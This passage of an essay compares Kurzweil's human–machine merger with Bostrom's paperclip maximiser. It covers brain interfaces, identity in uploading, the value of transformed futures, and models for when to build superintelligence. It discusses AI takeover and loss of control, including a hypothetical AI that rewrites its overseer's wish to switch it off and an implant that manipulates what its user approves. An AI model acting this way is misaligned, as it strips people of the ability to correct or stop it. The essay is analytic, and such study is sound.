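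Merging would not help if a machine became both hostile and unstoppable in the early 2030s, and it would be unnecessary as a defence if the machines of that decade were reliably safe. It could help if people can supervise AI at first but gradually lose the ability to follow what it is doing, because enhanced supervisors might keep up for longer. This is plausible if AI improves slowly, but brain interfaces would also have to arrive on time, and so far AI is much closer to Kurzweil's schedule than they are. If the merger slips by ten years and AI doesn't, the gap between them grows from 16 years to 26.

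Altman answers that there is no gap because the merge began years ago. His evidence is that phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines determine what we think. He admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. But these are examples of people losing control to machines they are closely connected to, so if this counts as merging, merging doesn't protect anyone.

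### Bostrom's doubts about brain interfaces

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to make anyone superintelligent. *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, lists his reasons: the implants carry serious health risks, our eyes, ears and hands are already hard to compete with, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The eye alone sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. A healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant by looking at a screen.

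A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania adds that people can already type faster than they can make meaningful decisions. This is a strong objection to Musk's claim that the problem is one of speed.

Bostrom concluded that a large gain in intelligence would require upgrading nearly the whole brain. But anyone who could build an artificial replacement for nearly the whole brain could also build a human-level AI without brain surgery. If so, a merger deep enough to keep up with superintelligence depends on the technology it is supposed to protect people from.

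Some of his objections now look weaker than others. He argued that people couldn't download thoughts from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Software can now learn one person's patterns from examples, as it does in the speech implants, so a translator between brains no longer seems impossible. Health risks should also fall with practice.

Another reply, from participants in the reading group, was that a team of people and AI would be more intelligent than AI alone because people would cover the AI's weak points. Chess used to be the standard example. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers of their own. Human partners helped while chess programs had weaknesses that people could see, but the programs are now so strong that a person rarely improves their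 moves.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom on balance favoured enhancing human biology, for example by genetic engineering. He thought it might make people safer, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition to superintelligence. He wrote that enhancement would not let us "keep up with the machines", and that it would bring superintelligence sooner because cleverer people would be better at computer science. But smarter people are not necessarily more cautious, and one member of the reading group pointed out that they can also have more dangerous ideas.

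### Which part would be in charge?

Suppose the machine part of a merged mind takes a thousandth of a second for each step of a plan, and the biological part takes a full second to approve one. If the person approves every tenth step, ten steps take 1.01 seconds. A rival who skips the approvals needs only a hundredth of a second, so he is about a hundred times as fast. If she approved only one step in every ten thousand, she would take just 10% longer than he does, but she would know very little about what the rest of her mind was doing. This loss of influence can happen without anyone planning it, because people who check less often win more often.

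*Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in favour of merging, suggests that the brain might stay useful after a merger because people know a great deal that they have never written down and may not be aware of knowing. A direct connection could make this knowledge available to AI. Once the machine had learned it, though, the brain would no longer be necessary.

Joining a machine to a brain also does not determine the machine's goals. An implant trained to offer suggestions that people approve of could succeed by giving good advice, but if it could also write information into the brain, it could succeed by changing what the person approves of. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser with access to the neurons of the person holding its off switch might be able to remove her wish to press it, instead of having to trick or overpower her. A close connection could therefore make a machine with bad goals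 harder to control.

The safest kind of merger would add a blank layer of artificial neurons that learned everything from the brain it was attached to. Such a layer would have no goals from earlier training, and this is the most charitable way to read Kurzweil's talk of extending the neocortex. But it could presumably learn only as fast as the brain could teach it, and children take years to learn what they know. An AI that was already trained would make the person more capable on the first day, but it would bring whatever goals its training had given it. People in a hurry to catch up with other machines would be tempted to choose the trained one.

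### Enhanced people and everyone else

Even a merged mind with entirely human goals might be dangerous, because some people want to rule and some hate others, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't. If one person or group became thousands of times as intelligent as everyone else, they could gain a decisive strategic advantage just as a machine could. Altman's argument about two species competing for dominance would then apply to merged and unmerged humans.

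Musk answers that everybody should have the technology. That would be hard to achieve with surgery. Giving an implant to eight billion people between 2035 and 2045 would take 800 million operations a year, while the world's surgeons now perform roughly 300 million major operations a year in total. Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that each upgrade would also mean another trip to hospital. Nanobots or ultrasound, if they worked, would avoid the need for surgery.

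Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects access to be unequal by design. Torres argues that the billionaires who own the technology "will never permit the masses to join them", and cites their bunkers and gated communities as evidence of how they like to live. This is too confident, because companies generally want more customers, and billions of people who will never be rich own smartphones. But even a short period of exclusive access could be dangerous. If the first thousand people to merge gained a decisive advantage, they would decide whether anyone else got the chance.

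People who don't want to merge might have little choice. A lawyer whose competitors have implants that let them absorb a case file in a minute will lose her clients, even if no law requires her to have one. *Humanity's Next Leap* holds that each person has a right to decide, but it treats this pressure as its main worry and leaves open whether opting out will be possible. Competition would also push people towards whichever implants did the most with the least supervision.

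### Would the merged person still be you?

Merging protects people only if they survive it. Someone with an implant and a healthy brain clearly does, but the later stages of Kurzweil's forecast go much further. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from Chalmers's 2010 analysis of the singularity, says that to match the speed and capacity of machines we would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) likewise describes the later stages of enhancement as uploading or the gradual replacement of the nervous system.

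Uploading a person's mind raises the separate questions of whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so silicon would work as well as neurons. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

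Chalmers argues that a patient would remain conscious if surgeons replaced his brain bit by bit with circuits that did exactly what the old parts did. The patient would behave as before throughout, and would keep telling everyone that he was conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing some tiny part, perhaps one neuron, would have to switch it off, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see only in black and white, say, and sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too.

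The argument against fading is the weaker of the two. Some people who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, so it is possible to be badly wrong about one's own experience. They bump into furniture, whereas the man with the replaced brain would not. But a biological theorist can say that his words come from the new circuits, which copy the old ones perfectly, so he would report no change even if his experience had faded. The argument also assumes perfect copies. Bostrom thought that cruder technology would come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind", which might not keep the original's values either.

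An upload could be conscious without being you. Chalmers compares it to a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. If somebody kills you and spares the twin, you are still dead. He then imagines that a machine scans a man called Dave and starts up a digital copy, DigiDave, without harming the original, BioDave. BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends, seems to be Dave, while DigiDave seems to be a new person with the same memories. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

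Gradual replacement, by contrast, suggests that a person could survive uploading. In one thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, and after 100 months none of the original is left. If he survives each operation, he survives the whole process. Anyone who denies that he survives has to say that one of the operations killed him, or that he died gradually. But if replacing 1% can kill, the same question arises for replacing a single neuron, and then it seems that the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us all the time. If Dave survives the process over 100 months, he should also survive it over an afternoon, and perhaps over a few seconds, at which point it closely resembles scanning his brain and destroying it.

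These arguments can't both be right about destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive it, but he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement of the brain.

Derek Parfit, whom Chalmers follows closely here, concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to a later one, and that it can matter just as much when the two are not identical. Suppose surgeons could move each half of your brain into a new body. If only one half survived the operation, you would wake up in that half's new body. If both survived, there would be two different people, and you couldn't be identical to both. Yet it would be odd to call this death, since the operation would have succeeded twice. Parfit wrote about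 brain division and teleportation, but his view extends easily to uploading.

| What a person needs in order to survive | Gradual replacement | Brain scanned and destroyed | Brain scanned and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain or body | Death | Death | The original survives; the upload is somebody else |
| Psychological continuity | Survival | Survival | Disputed, since two people share one past |
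| To be the closest successor | Survival | Survival | The original survives; the upload is somebody else |
| Parfit: continuity matters, identity doesn't | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |

All the entries for survival assume that the upload is conscious.

Parfit's view is less comforting about a million-fold enhancement than about a faithful copy. Suppose that each year a merged person keeps 80% of her remaining direct links, such as memories and habits, to the person she was at the start. After ten years she has about 11% of the original links, and after twenty about 1%. Each year's person is still connected to the previous year's, but hardly anything of the first person is left. The same is true to some extent of an old woman and the child she once was. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete change of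 mental architecture, provided that it is gradual and each stage is continuous with the last.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is much more doubtful in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview about her book *Artificial You*. She discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition pays to have his mind copied into an android. The android has his memories and is delighted with the result, but the man wakes up in his old body, still with the condition. Schneider thinks the same issues arise with gradual replacement. She also challenges people who, like Kurzweil, identify a person with a pattern of information. If a person is a pattern, an enhancement that changes the pattern enough will end that person, and Kurzweil's enhancements are meant to change it a great deal.

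She is right that anyone who believes in patterns needs to explain how much change a pattern can survive. Her doubts about gradual replacement are less convincing, because she has to say what goes wrong in a process that at no point resembles a death. Kurzweil's "You 2" is an easier case, because it would be built from far less information than a brain scan provides and would be closer to a good imitation of the person.

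Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards calling teleportation survival and 31% towards calling it death. Among those who favoured a psychological-continuity theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological theory. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) later asked about uploading itself. A little over half of respondents leaned towards death and just over a quarter towards survival.

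No experiment would settle whether an upload is the original person, because it would claim to be the original either way. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly replaced brains, the belief that the process kills will seem faintly ridiculous. He may well be right, but that wouldn't show that the belief was false. If the biological view is correct and everybody uploads, merging kills everyone, just as the paperclip maximiser would, even though the uploads would still report that they had survived.

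Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would mean human extinction, and Torres calls uploaded minds an entirely new species. Torres may be right about the species, but that doesn't determine whether any particular person would survive. If everyone alive gradually replaced their brain and body, and Chalmers is right that a person can survive this, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nobody had died.

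## Why does one transformed universe count as a catastrophe and the other as a triumph?

Both scenarios end with an intelligence from Earth spreading through space and rearranging the matter it finds. Bostrom's machine fills a growing region of space with paperclip factories, and in Kurzweil's sixth epoch, ordinary matter becomes computronium. A reader who didn't know the source might take Kurzweil's own description for a warning. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he told the magazine *What Is Enlightenment?* that the expanding intelligence would "convert and absorb into itself all the matter and energy that it encounters".

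The older version of the paperclip story resembles Kurzweil's scenario even more closely. In Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, the machine turned the solar system into computing material, which is roughly what Kurzweil expects to happen to it. An astronomer watching from another star could hardly tell the two outcomes apart, yet Yudkowsky called his a catastrophe and Kurzweil described his as the universe waking up.

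Kurzweil's civilisation might leave more of the universe alone than a paperclip maximiser would. In his 2005 book he cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that all the matter in the universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, and pointed out that 0.01% of it would still provide 10⁸⁶. The rest could stay as it was, including any natural processes the intelligence wanted to keep, whereas a paperclip maximiser would want that 99.99% too. But Kurzweil also calls saturating the universe with intelligence "our ultimate fate" in the same book, so it isn't clear how much he means to spare.

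Praising one ending and dreading the other requires a view about what makes a future worth having. Who does the converting may explain part of the difference. The New Republic's *The Prophet* contrasts HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with Kurzweil's fusion of human and machine minds, which has no hostile outsider in it. But few would call it a triumph if a merged civilisation, all of whose members were once ordinary people, chose to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

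### Human survival

The simplest objection to the paperclip scenario is that it kills eight billion people who don't want to die. People can accept this objection without a theory about the value of distant galaxies.

Survival can't be all that matters, though. Suppose the maximiser kept ten thousand people in a comfortable reserve and used everything else for paperclips. Humanity would have survived, but nearly everyone would call the outcome a catastrophe, partly because billions had died and partly because the survivors' descendants could never leave the reserve.

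Whether humanity survives Kurzweil's scenario depends on who counts as human. In 2005 he asked whether someone with ten nanobots in his brain would still be human, then asked about 500 million, and wondered whether anyone would draw the line at 650 million. He is right that such a line would be silly, but people with enough nanobots could still differ from humans, just as adults differ from children even though nobody can name the second at which a child becomes an adult.

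Kurzweil defines being human as belonging to a civilisation that seeks to extend its boundaries. This definition includes merged minds of almost any kind, but it fits badly with people who are content to live as their grandparents did. We also can't use it to judge whether extending boundaries is good, which matters because a paperclip maximiser extends its own as far as it can.

### Conscious experience

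In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society more complex and technologically advanced than anything on Earth, but with no conscious beings to benefit from its wealth. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Someone who thinks only conscious experience has value would consider such a society worth no more than a universe of paperclips, provided the paperclip machinery felt nothing either.

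Kurzweil accepts much of this. He bases morality on respect for consciousness and expects the saturated universe to be conscious. But he concedes that no objective test can detect consciousness, so by his own account the universe of the sixth epoch could lack what he values most without any outside observer being able to tell. Like the functionalists, he argues that a detailed enough copy of a brain would be conscious whatever it was made of. This argument is reasonable for uploads but much weaker for computronium, which engineers would arrange to compute as densely as possible, whether or not the result resembled a brain.

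Economic competition could lead to a good or a bad outcome. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a blog's extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, considers an economy of uploaded workers. Bostrom thought it quite possible that people do most jobs best when they are joyful and eager, in which case the most efficient economy would also be a very happy one. But he thought pleasure and pain might disappear in the longer run, because they may not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind. He thought it would be good to keep some way to intervene if things went wrong, and perhaps a way for minds to stop existing if their lives became worse than nothing.

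### The full set of human values

Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that consciousness wouldn't be enough to make a future valuable. He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth", and supported this by imagining minds with all but one of our values.

A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might give itself feelings that people enjoy, such as the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring that it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no interest in experience, and turn itself into something that wasn't conscious. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this last case was possible.

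The examples imply a claim about how values combine. Suppose a future scores 1 on nine values and 0 on a tenth, where 1 is the highest possible score. Adding the scores gives nine-tenths of the maximum, while multiplying them gives zero. Yudkowsky thinks at least some values combine as if they were multiplied. This is convincing for consciousness, since a discovery that nobody experiences seems to lack most of what makes discoveries good. It is less convincing for boredom, because a mind that relives one wonderful afternoon forever still has something of worth, even if its existence is poorer than it might have been.

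One might expect any intelligent mind to get bored, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky replies that it is useful only up to a point. Suppose a mind has a trillion seconds, about 32,000 years, and can try one new experience per second. The values of these experiences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mind wants the highest total. If it tries n of them and then repeats the best, it loses roughly

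n/2 + 10¹²/n

compared with having the best experience all along. The loss is smallest when n is about 1.4 million. The mind should therefore explore for about 16 days and spend the remaining 32,000 years on repetition. People want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to the clumsiness of natural selection: it turned useful habits into permanent desires.

His conclusion is also open to challenge from the other direction. *On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, considers a machine that maximises U + W, where U represents our values and W is an alien goal. Suppose W can only range from 0 to 1. If the best possible future scores 1,000 on U, the machine will never choose one that scores below 999, because W could not make up for a larger loss. Adding a limited alien goal to a complete set of human values therefore does little harm, whereas Yudkowsky's examples all involve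 leaving a value out. But the number of paperclips has no such limit, so adding it to our values could be just as bad as leaving one of them out.

If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, the argument may also prove too much. People disagree about how much freedom, pleasure, tradition and achievement matter. A future shaped with superhuman thoroughness by one person's values might then look worthless to another, and Kurzweil's triumph would be a catastrophe for anyone who ranked these things differently. But people with different values can usually agree that each other's lives are worth living, so we can't infer that all such futures are equally bad. This agreement also counts against the extreme version of the claim that value is fragile.

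Yudkowsky's reply to people who would let the future go its own way is more convincing. They picture a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures and purposes we can't imagine. He would welcome that too, but he says that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't value variety, so nothing in its world would work to create those beings.

### Intelligence as an end in itself

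When asked in 2003 whether expanding intelligence was an end in itself, Kurzweil said "I suppose you could say" that it was. In 2005 he wrote that the purpose of the universe and of our lives is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

Taken literally, this would make the Riemann machine close to ideal, since it uses all its computing material to find out something nobody knew. Even a paperclip maximiser would have to learn a lot of physics, although the clips would compute nothing.

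Kurzweil's answer is better than his slogan suggests. He defines knowledge as information that has meaning for conscious beings, including music and art. He also calls death a tragedy because it destroys the knowledge that makes up a person, so the paperclip scenario would be eight billion such tragedies. *The matter and energy in our vicinity will become infused…* quotes a passage in which he expects matter to take on our civilisation's creativity, beauty and ability to love, as well as its intelligence.

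But this richer ideal is close to Yudkowsky's, and more computing power doesn't guarantee it. Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects AI to grow out of our society and merge with us, and so to reflect our values. He admitted in 2005 that this strategy was vague and not foolproof.

### Children or replacements?

Some people would accept the end of humanity if something worthy took its place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name, and Minsky later used the same phrase.

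Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a September 2025 interview with Patel, a podcaster. He argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons: no single body governs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. The last reason is the weakest, because the most intelligent people don't generally run the world, although the gap between them and everyone else is tiny compared with the one Sutton has in mind.

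Sutton sees the change as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He said that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and be able to change it deliberately. This doesn't describe today's neural networks well, because their developers only partly understand them. Sutton thinks we can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them.

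Patel objected that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. When Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that he is open to change, Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, teaching them honesty and a refusal to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but suggested that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

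That condition matters more than anything he said about kinship. A paperclip maximiser would pass every test in his four-part argument, since it would be a designed intelligence that had gained resources and power, but it would fail this condition because nobody agreed to it. Someone who believes in worthy successors needs a standard of worth, and consent is one that people would bring from their own morality, as Yudkowsky would expect.

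### Could a paperclip world have a culture?

Arun argues that the paperclip world might be far richer than people assume. Making clips on a vast scale would require mining, space travel, new science and enormous amounts of energy. The machines might need play and art to keep thinking creatively. If the system made different kinds of software compete and kept whatever worked best, some machines might form partnerships and communities, with something like friendship or hatred. His best argument is that evolution selected our ancestors only for reproduction, and music and civilisation came out of it.

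A commenter on *On the fragility of values* made the same point with carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large amounts even though nobody is trying to maximise it.

The example also shows the weakness of the argument. Industry emits carbon dioxide because burning fuel is often the cheapest way to get energy, and would emit less if another way were cheaper. A paperclip maximiser would likewise keep artists only while art was the most efficient way to get good ideas about steel. Natural selection had no designer to remove our ancestors' love of music as a waste of calories, but a superintelligence could design workers without such extras. When it ran out of other metal, it would also have a reason to melt down the workers. If they contained a millionth of all its metal, scrapping them would raise the final number of paperclips by about a millionth.

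Arun's argument is stronger if the central machine loses control. Machines that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly fewer into clips would multiply, and clip-making might dwindle to a leftover behaviour. Even under central control, some machines might go rogue, like cancer cells, and survive because hunting them down would take too many resources. Such a world could contain a great deal of value, but also a great deal of suffering, because nothing in this process selects against pain. Arun accepts that the result would be catastrophic for humanity.

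### Changing the cases

Changing the endings slightly makes these views easier to tell apart. Suppose the maximiser fills the galaxy with conscious workers who love making paperclips. Someone who values only pleasure should call this a splendid outcome, at least once trillions of happy lives outweigh the deaths of everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky would call it dull, because the workers never learn, choose or do anything else. Most people would probably agree with him that variety matters, but still think this galaxy much better than one without any feeling.

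Suppose Kurzweil's merger succeeds, and the merged civilisation proves theorems, composes symphonies and spreads to other stars, but its members stopped being conscious at some stage of the upgrade. They would still report that they were happy. If only intelligence matters, nothing has gone wrong, but on Kurzweil's own fuller view the project has failed, because knowledge requires somebody to whom it means something. This ending may be worse than the paperclip ending with the happy workers, even though it looks much more like a triumph.

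A third possibility is that humans die out and a kind, curious and happy species of machines succeeds them. How the humans died makes a large difference. If the machines killed them, the successors' happiness doesn't undo the crime. If people gradually chose to have no children and lived out their lives in comfort, the succession violated nobody's rights, and Sutton could call it voluntary. Someone might still regret the loss of humanity, much as people regret the death of a language whose last speakers happily switched to another.

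The false utopia that Bostrom described in 2003 is harder to recognise, because everyone in it may be alive and content. One thing they may lack is being needed. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if superintelligence went well and human labour became obsolete, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". He compares people to a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure. People could still set themselves challenges, as they do in sport, but some may feel that a challenge matters less if a machine could meet it instantly.

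The difference may also lie in whether individuality survives. Torres expects uploaded minds to share memories and personality traits until they merge into one amorphous hive mind, and regards this as a loss. Kurzweil, in a conversation printed in his 2005 book, said that the unbridgeable separateness of human minds was "not a plus", and that machines could merge and keep their individuality at the same time. If he is wrong that they can do both, his triumph might be a false utopia, and the merged mind might not miss the individuality it had lost.

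### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Whether each case counts as a catastrophe also depends on how existential risk is defined. Some people use the term to mean human extinction, but Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth and its potential. A paperclip maximiser is arguably such life, so its victory wouldn't clearly bring intelligent life to an end. And if "potential" just means the power to do things, the machine fulfils it. In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to refer to the potential for "desirable" development, so applying it now requires a judgement about value.

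| Ending | Human extinction | Loss of intelligent life or its power | Loss of desirable potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paperclip scenario | Yes | Arguably not | Yes |
| Paperclip makers who enjoy their work | Yes | Arguably not | Yes, unless happiness is enough |
| Kurzweil's merger as he imagines it | Only if merged people aren't human | No | No |
| Merged civilisation that feels nothing | Only if merged people aren't human | No | Yes, if consciousness matters |
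| Happy successors | Yes | No | Not if they are worthy |
| False utopia | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

Bostrom's 2002 paper also had a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity never develops into something posthuman. By that standard, a world that permanently rejected Kurzweil's technologies would be an existential disaster even if its people lived peacefully and well for a million years, though someone who values human survival would call it a success.

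### The charge that both scenarios share an ideal

Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, attack the ideal behind that category. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the values driving much of the effort to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes came with them. On their account, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. If they are right, people who fear the paperclip maximiser and people who look forward to the merger are arguing about how to reach the same posthuman future, while neglecting those alive now.

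The historical connection is real. The paperclip example first appeared on the Extropians mailing list. Extropianism is one of the seven movements, and Kurzweil's 2005 book approvingly quotes its founder, Max More. Bostrom's list of crunches included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant.

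However, an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Globaia, which presents the paper's argument for a general audience, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. Defenders of enhancement say they want people to choose it freely, whereas eugenic governments sterilised people by force. This difference is important, but it gets smaller if people who refuse an implant can't find work.

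The charge of neglecting present people is stronger against some arguments than others. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people today would. Anyone who accepts this calculation without qualification could justify ignoring almost any present suffering to reduce that risk slightly. But in 2003 Bostrom wanted every living person to receive a significant share of a superintelligence's benefits, and Kurzweil complains that people are dying now because of delays in medicine.

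Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to fear the paperclip maximiser, which would kill them all, so the case against it doesn't depend on Bostrom's sum. The same person may want the cures Kurzweil promises, but has no reason to mind if nobody ever turns a distant galaxy into computronium.

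## What do the two scenarios recommend doing now?

In the 2003 paper that described the paperclip factories, Bostrom advises building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, but thinks some machines are too dangerous to build.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be safer to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He thought that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. A friendly superintelligence could then protect them from other dangers, such as wars fought with nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of ending humanity and superintelligence a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology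 comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

Hurrying looks worse if the extra time would make superintelligence safer. If waiting cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly less than the 20% risk of rushing. Bostrom didn't estimate how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. His example is also dated, because AI has advanced much further since 2003 than the nanotechnology he feared, though engineered diseases could replace nanotechnology in the argument.

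### A sum for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question with a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence isn't safe for them either.

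He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07% a year, and could then expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, though Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

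He then lets people choose when to launch. Each year of waiting costs lives, because about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, but it also gives safety researchers more time. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year makes the launch about two percentage points safer. It costs slightly less than that, because a fifth of the people who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. A short delay is therefore worthwhile. The best delay, t\*, is

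t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online gives these delays, among others.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
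|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and people don't need to wait long if it succeeds quickly. The longest delays come in between.

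Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the best choice under a 50% risk that research can't reduce is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice in the model is never to launch. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Nobody knows how good life with a superintelligence would be, so the model can't determine the best choice in such a case.

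Bostrom's more detailed versions assume that safety research will go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In one version, where human-level AI is five years away and the risk is 20%, people should skip those five years if that were possible, then pause for 1.3 years before releasing the system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is good advice if a company with a finished system will wait, but he concedes that today's leader is ahead by only a few months.

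### Whose lives count?

The best delay depends on how long a person has left to live. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects another 60. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would probably shorten the delay, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose.

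Counting future generations has a much larger effect, in favour of delay. A year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths at the present death rate, but by Bostrom's 2013 calculation it would save more lives than that if it cut the risk of extinction by only a millionth of a percentage point. He left this kind of calculation out of the 2026 paper, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

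Delaying AI would still harm future people if another disaster wiped out humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the danger from AI and found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and research again removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. On Binder's approach, people should launch AGI when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, compared with about 19% in Bostrom's basic model with the same rate of research. Selfish developers would accept the higher figure, so Binder warned that better safety methods might just encourage them to launch earlier.

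Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can refuse a launch that risks killing everyone. Even if most people would gain on average, it doesn't follow that a company may take the risk on behalf of those who object.

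In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, Agar thinks we should assume we will solve the problem of unfriendly AI and not let fear of very improbable disasters delay the benefits. That would be sensible if the disaster were very improbable, but people disagree about whether it is.

### Calls for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, because they think training would leave it with the wrong goals. In their 2025 book they call for an international treaty to ban advanced AI, the computers needed to build it, and research into better AI methods. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be ready to bomb an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails.

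They don't want the ban to be permanent. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced geniuses. Bostrom's own model can also support a similar conclusion. If the risk is 99% and research removes 1% of it each year, the best choice in the basic version is to wait 35 years, and if research removes none of it, the best choice is never to launch. The main disagreement is therefore about how likely disaster is and how far research can reduce the risk.

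In October 2025, a broader group signed a less detailed statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it along with public figures from the American left and right. The statement doesn't explain how governments should enforce the ban or measure agreement.

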